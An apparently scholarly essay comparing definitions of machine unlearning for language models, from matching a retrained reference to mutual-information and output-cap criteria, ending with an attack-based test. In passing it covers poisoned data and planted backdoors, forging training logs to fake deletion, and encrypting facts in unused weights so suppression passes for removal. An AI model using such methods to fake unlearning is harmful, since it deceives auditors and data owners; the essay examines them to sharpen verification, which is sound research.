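Yoon and colleagues want researchers to reserve "machine unlearning" for an exact or approximate match to a reference model retrained without the forget set. They argue that most other goals depend on a policy about what the model should forget. Someone who wants a model to forget how to make bombs has to decide how much ordinary chemistry it should also forget, and someone who wants it to forget that Paris is the capital of France has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. When the forget set is precisely specified, the retrained model's behavior determines the answers to such questions.

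Their proposal would reclassify much of the research on language models. TOFU's original scoring compares a model with a retrained reference, but several later papers dropped the reference and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as a success. WMDP never had a reference, so by this standard it measures how well an ability is suppressed. A lower score also isn't always closer to the reference, because a retrained model may get some answers partly right, and a model that refuses everything will score below it.

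The definition can also require more than developers want. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained its model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems. The company could make its model refuse those problems while keeping the general skill it gained from them, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. But if a model retrained without the solutions lacks that skill, the unlearned model must lose it too. Poisoned training data, planted to cause bad behaviour, provide a similar test, because developers want to remove the behaviour and don't care whether the model can recite the data. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often left the behaviour in place.

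A model can also satisfy the definition and still know the fact. Suppose Wilhelm Wattenbach's heirs have one biography deleted from the training data, but two encyclopaedias that remain also give his birthplace. The retrained model answers "Rantzau", so the unlearned one may do the same. Yoon and colleagues accept this because the model learned the answer from data it was allowed to use. If the heirs want the model never to mention Rantzau, Yoon and colleagues think that goal should have another name.

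This is a sensible answer for deleting data, but it doesn't define what it means to remove a fact or an ability, which most safety research aims to do. One could put every document that states or implies the fact into $F$, but would then have to decide where to stop. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a developer removing Spiderman should also delete photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue might remove Spiderman, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody objected to.

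A model that has unlearned $F$ can also fail the definition. If a developer removes $F$ completely and then trains the model on a year of news, the model no longer matches one trained only on $R$. The reference model should therefore get the same later training.

Retraining a large commercial model to obtain a reference is usually infeasible. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be clear even if it is hard to reach. Researchers could use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the model received $F$, provided they say what the substitute fails to capture.

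### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that weights alone cannot prove that a developer has unlearned anything. This is because each training step averages the adjustments computed from a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average.

Imagine a model with a single weight. One batch contains two documents that would individually raise the weight by 3 and by 7, so the training step raises it by the average, 5. The second document's owner asks for its deletion. The developer finds two other documents that would raise the weight by 4 and by 6, and rewrites the training log to list those instead. The log now describes a correct training run without the deleted document, but the developer hasn't changed the model.

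Thudi and colleagues call this forging and show that it works on standard models and datasets, to within a small error at each step. An inspector could rerun the steps in the log and find nothing wrong. Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle built from bricks lent by several friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical one that is still unused, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone.

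"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" argues that defining unlearning as closeness to retrained weights is contradictory, because the same weights would count as both unlearned and not unlearned. It concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, which a developer has to let outsiders audit.

The argument shows that a developer can't prove unlearning by showing that the weights *could* have come from the remaining data. It is less convincing against Yoon and colleagues' definition, which is based on how probable each set of weights is under a fixed training procedure. Thudi and colleagues answer that the developer could choose batches with whatever probabilities make the two distributions equal. But doing so changes the training procedure and uses the deleted document to choose the batches. In the example, the developer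 picked 4 and 6 because together they imitate 3 and 7. If the deleted document had raised the weight by 9 instead of 7, the step would have been 6 and the developer would have needed other stand-ins. The model therefore still depends on the deleted document, regardless of what the log records.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) treats verifying unlearning as a problem in cryptography. The company first publishes a proof that it trained the model on a particular dataset. After a deletion request, it proves that it ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the deleted record is missing from the new dataset. This shows that the knowledge is gone from the model only if the procedure reliably removes it. If the procedure were gradient ascent, the company could prove that it ran it correctly, and the knowledge might still be in the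 weights.

### Equal uncertainty, and a refusal

Sun and colleagues define unlearning for single facts. Let $x$ be a person, $r$ a relation such as "born in", and $Y$ the possible answers. The unlearned model should be about as uncertain as a model trained without the fact:

$$H_{\text{unlearned}}(Y \mid x, r) \approx H_{\text{reference}}(Y \mid x, r).$$

They add that if a modern chat model doesn't make things up, it will refuse to answer when it doesn't know, so a refusal should be its most probable reply.

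Suppose a model that never learned Wattenbach's birthplace gives Berlin a probability of 0.4, Vienna 0.3, and Rantzau, Geneva and Hamburg 0.1 each, for an entropy of 1.42. An unlearned model that gives Rantzau 0.4, Berlin 0.3 and the others 0.1 each has the same entropy, so it meets the condition even though it still gives the correct answer, Rantzau, the highest probability. DF-MCQ aims for equal probabilities, which have an entropy of 1.61, higher than that of the model that never learned the fact.

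Comparing the whole distributions corrects the mistake. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ignorant model is about 0.36 for the model that favours Rantzau and about 0.20 for the model with even odds. So the model with even odds is closer to real ignorance in this example, although comparing entropies would rank the model that knows the answer as closer.

The two conditions are compatible only if the entropy calculation leaves out refusals, because when a model refuses 99 times in 100, there is almost no uncertainty about its next reply. Refusals are also easy to produce without removing any knowledge. Chen and colleagues did this by steering a model and leaving its weights unchanged. And a model that lacks the knowledge may not refuse. Yoon and colleagues expect a retrained model to make up plausible answers when the evidence is missing, and they don't count this against the unlearning.

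### No information about the answer

Deeb and Roger require the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, to have no mutual information with the answer $Y$:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

Suppose a model is asked whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, with the two years equally likely beforehand, and unlearning makes it always give the wrong year. Its accuracy is zero, which would look like perfect forgetting on most benchmarks. But anyone who knows the model always gives the wrong year can reverse its answer, so the weights still contain one bit of information, the most that a choice between two equally likely years can hold. Over many such questions, a model that had lost the facts would be right about half the time.

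This condition also has a gap if one applies it to each question separately. Suppose two invented people are each equally likely to have been born in 1948 or 1949, and the weights record only whether they were born in the same year. The mutual information between the weights and each person's birth year is then zero. Yet anyone who has the weights and looks up the first person's birth year can work out the second's. One has to apply the condition to all the forgotten answers together, which in this case gives one bit of mutual information. Deeb and Roger's retraining test can in principle catch such a case, since the attacker receives some of the forgotten facts.

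Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition, so it needs a separate requirement that the model keep its other abilities.

A model can unfairly fail to meet a definition of unlearning when the fact to be removed is guessable. Someone who knows little about the WHO can still rule out a founding date a million years ago. Similarly, if a model may keep its general knowledge of history, its weights will carry some information about many dates it never read. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using only unguessable facts, but this excludes much of what people want removed. For example, a step in a dangerous chemical procedure may follow partly from ordinary chemistry.

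A natural extension is to ask only for information beyond what the remaining data $R$ supply:

$$I(U(\theta); Y \mid R) = 0.$$

Matching the retrained reference exactly guarantees this. If the unlearned weights always follow the distribution that training on $R$ produces, then changing the deleted fact while keeping $R$ the same can't change that distribution. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model with all its weights set to zero is also unaffected by the deleted fact but doesn't match the reference. Matching the reference is the stronger condition because it also determines what the model keeps.

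### Information that nobody can use yet

Mutual information measures what an investigator with unlimited computing power could learn from the weights. Suppose a developer encrypts 1,000 forgotten facts, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, with a 128-bit key and hides the result in unused weights. In practice, nobody without the key can read the facts. But for someone who has the weights, only the key is unknown. At most 128 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information between the weights and the facts is at least 872 of the original 1,000 bits.

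*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses encrypted messages to explain why this measure can mislead. An intercepted message may have high mutual information with an opponent's plans and still be worthless to the person who intercepted it. The paper proposes measuring only what a limited observer could use. The limits define a set $\mathcal{V}$ of ways to make predictions, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) gives formulas for it. For weights $W$, the usable information is

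$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(W \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W).$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when predicting $Y$ without the weights $W$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W)$ is the lowest with them. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information.

The earlier model that always gives the WHO's founding year wrongly provides zero bits of usable information to an observer who can only trust or ignore it, because ignoring it is the better choice. If the observer can also reverse the answer, the same weights provide one bit.

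Processing a model's weights can therefore increase the usable information in them. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that processing a dataset can't create new information but can make existing information easier to use. Retraining an unlearned model on neighbouring facts does the same, provided those facts give no hint of the forgotten ones. A claim that no usable information remains has to specify which steps the attacker may take before reading the answer. If it covers only questions in a chat window, it doesn't apply to someone who has the weights and a graphics card.

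So there is good reason to count information even if no current attacker can extract it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and attacks may later improve or keys leak. For a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and expects to replace the model in a year, the amount of information attackers can extract is a fairer measure of risk. But the company should call the result obfuscation rather than removal, since anyone with the key could recover all the facts in the encrypted example.

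### A cap on revealing replies

Other definitions concern only what a user can see. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, require that for any question $x$ and any target fact $k$, the new model $M'$ satisfies

$$\Pr[\,y \in \mathcal{Y}(k) \mid x; M'\,] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{Y}(k)$ is the set of replies that reveal the fact. The model's overall ability should stay about the same.

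Their method, CURE, shows that this can be far from removal. The original model first drafts a reply. A search program then looks through a database of forbidden facts for any that resemble the draft, and a small LoRA add-on checks the draft and rewrites it if it reveals one of them. The original weights never change, and the database gives the complete system a second copy of the facts, in plain text.

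A small $\varepsilon$ also gives less protection than it seems to, because users can ask the same question many times, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did.

The cap is also too strict for an ignorant model. A model that has never learned whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949 will guess the right year half the time. Almost any working model will exceed the cap if the question contains the fact and asks the model to repeat it. The definition has no reference model for estimating how often an ignorant model would give revealing replies.

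CURE itself falls well short of the condition. One of its test questions asks about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" instead of naming the author. Kim and colleagues report that CURE reduced leakage on such indirect questions by 69.2 per cent, which leaves almost a third of the original leakage. RMU reduced it by only 6.7 per cent, and a method that filters the questions by 11.2 per cent.

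### When hiding the answer is enough

For some purposes, controlling the model's outputs can be enough. Ren and colleagues argue that a commercial service may need only to keep the model from reproducing the material under expected conditions of use. In that case, they think developers can reasonably prefer suppression to removal, although removal should remain a research goal.

A further reason, from Bogen and colleagues, is that removing data from a model's training set doesn't guarantee that the information won't appear in its outputs. A model retrained without somebody's phone number can still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user tells a retrained model where a person lives and how old they are, the model might infer their state of health from what it learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues also describe CommonCanvas, an image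 model that was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but can still draw him when asked, because it learned about him from people's personal photographs. If the legal complaint is about the images a model generates, only some control on its outputs addresses it.

A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the complete system must contain information about him even if the image model doesn't. Copyright law also has no formula for deciding when two pictures are too similar, so no filter can enforce the rule perfectly. Bogen and colleagues suggest judging developers by whether they made reasonable efforts. They would also consider how a user obtained the forbidden output, since an elaborate attack is different from an ordinary question.

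Suppression is the wrong method if a law requires a company to remove particular records from its training data. Bogen and colleagues say that removing illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, may be necessary but not sufficient.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that the depth of unlearning should depend on the threat. They consider suppression enough to stop a chatbot from reciting copyrighted text to people who can only send it questions. For memorised personal data, they require weakening the information in the hidden states. For hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors, they require "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a retrained model, and they found no method that reliably achieves it.

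Shankar and colleagues' classification is about attackers, so it doesn't settle what the law requires. They place personal data in the middle category, whereas Ren and colleagues think data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal. Both could be right, because a company may be legally required to delete someone's data even if no attacker is likely to look for it.

### Where the target ends

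A definition of unlearning also has to specify what the model should forget. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that the forget set is short, but the model has to forget it under every possible wording. The model also has to keep all its other knowledge, which nobody can list. They call failure to forget the forget set under-forgetting and loss of other knowledge over-forgetting.

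The test set, SUITE, has four topics with 25 facts each. One topic is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and one of its facts is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question asks how many seconds it took. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any version of any of its questions.

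One experiment used RMU, with training questions from an older dataset, to make a small Llama model forget the Challenger facts. Direct questions then revealed only 4 per cent of the facts. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80 per cent, and reverse questions revealed all of them. The reverse questions overstate what the model still knows, though, because a model that knows only that a shuttle called Challenger broke up could guess many of the answers.

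Peleg and colleagues test for over-forgetting by asking about things that only resemble the target. One question has the same form as a question about the disaster, but asks how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Another asks about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean. After gradient difference with the older training data, the model's score on questions that shared only their form with those about the disaster fell from 36 to 6 per cent.

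Marking the boundary more carefully in the training data helped nearly every method. With SUITE's training questions, the share of facts that at least one question could extract from the NPO model fell from 96 to 12 per cent. RMU stayed at 100. Peleg and colleagues' method reached zero and kept the average score on other knowledge at 50.5 per cent, against 51.1 before unlearning. Because it teaches the model to refuse and SUITE tests only answers, the result shows that the method hides the right facts, but not whether it has removed them from the weights.

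### Subtracting what other sources support

Another question about the boundary is what the model should forget when permitted sources contain some of the same information as the deleted text. Suppose a model has trained on reports of the same event in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, and the developer has permission to use only the *Post*. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model should keep the facts that both newspapers report and lose the wording and details found only in the *Times*, which it calls the deleted text's marginal information.

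To measure it, they take the model's average next-word probabilities on the retained text and on the two texts combined. They then calculate the mutual information between a word and the set of probabilities it came from, which measures how well an observer could tell the two sets apart by seeing that word. If the mutual information is 0.1 bits, the best possible observer is right at most about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Unlearning trains the model to reduce the mutual information while keeping its predictions on the retained text.

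*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) recommends a related condition because outsiders can check it from outputs alone, whereas the retrained reference is usually unknown or impossible to audit.

Because the measure compares averages, it can be zero even when the model has forgotten nothing. Suppose the forget set contains the facts that Anna was born in Rantzau and Bernd in Berlin, and the retain set that Clara was born in Berlin and Dieter in Rantzau. A model that knows all four birthplaces gives Rantzau and Berlin equal probability on average in both sets, so the measure is zero. One could instead compare every forgotten sentence with every retained one, but perfect agreement would then force the model to give the same answer about Clara as about Dieter, and it would lose the retained facts. Xu and colleagues compare small batches during training, which avoids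 both extremes but doesn't remove the underlying problem. The measure also covers only outputs, so a model could satisfy it while earlier layers still compute Anna's birthplace.

### Six requirements

These counterexamples suggest what an adequate definition has to contain:

1. A stated target. Deleting a document, a fact and an ability are different aims, and a model can achieve one without the others.
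2. A counterfactual baseline. Without a model that never had the material, or some substitute for one, nobody can tell a lucky guess from a memory or an unusually low score from ignorance.
3. A named attacker. The definition should say whether the attacker can only ask questions or also has the weights, and how much computing power and outside information the attacker may use.
4. Coverage of the weights. Agreement between outputs is compatible with everything from complete removal to an add-on that rewrites the answers.
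5. Allowance for other data. The model should be free to keep whatever the remaining material teaches or implies, unless the stated target includes it.
6. Preserved utility. Otherwise a destroyed model would pass.

The table compares the definitions against these requirements. "Own version" means the definition compares possible versions of the same fact instead of two training runs.

| Definition | Target | Baseline | Attacker | Covers weights | Allows for other data | Utility |
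|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights match the retrained reference | Data | Retrained model | Has the weights, unlimited effort | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs match the retrained reference | Data | Retrained model | Asks questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal entropy and refusal | Fact | Model trained without the fact | Not stated | No | Entropy yes, refusal no | Not in the definition |
| Zero mutual information | Fact | Own version | Has the weights, unlimited effort | Yes | Only by excluding guessable facts | No |
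| Low marginal information | Data | Retained text | Sees word probabilities | No | Yes | Separate training goal |
| Cap on revealing replies | Fact | None | Asks any question | No | No | Yes |

Matching the retrained weights does best, but it is also the hardest to test, and it covers facts and abilities only if someone can identify every document that teaches them. A more testable condition keeps its baseline and replaces the comparison of weights with a comparison of attacks:

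$$\text{Success}\big(A(\Theta')\big) - \text{Success}\big(A(\Theta_R)\big) \le \eta \quad \text{for every attack } A \text{ in a stated class}.$$

Here success means learning the forgotten material, and $\eta$ is a small tolerance. A separate limit would apply to any loss of other abilities compared with the reference.

A model that always picks the wrong one when choosing between two years fails this condition if the class of attacks includes reversing the answer, because that attack succeeds every time on the unlearned model but only half the time on the reference model. A model that guesses because it doesn't know the answer passes. Feng and colleagues objected to optimised prompts because such prompts can supply the answer themselves. Running each attack on both models also guards against this.

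Deeb and Roger's retraining test is a special case that doesn't require training a reference model, because the facts it uses are independent and a reference model should score close to chance on them. For knowledge that people can partly infer, such as hazardous biology, a tester needs an actual reference model. The closest available are the pairs of filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

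Passing any number of attacks can't show that a model meets the condition, because the stated class will usually contain attacks nobody has tried, though failing one shows that it doesn't. A developer who reports success should therefore name the attacks, the effort put into them and the reference model's score.
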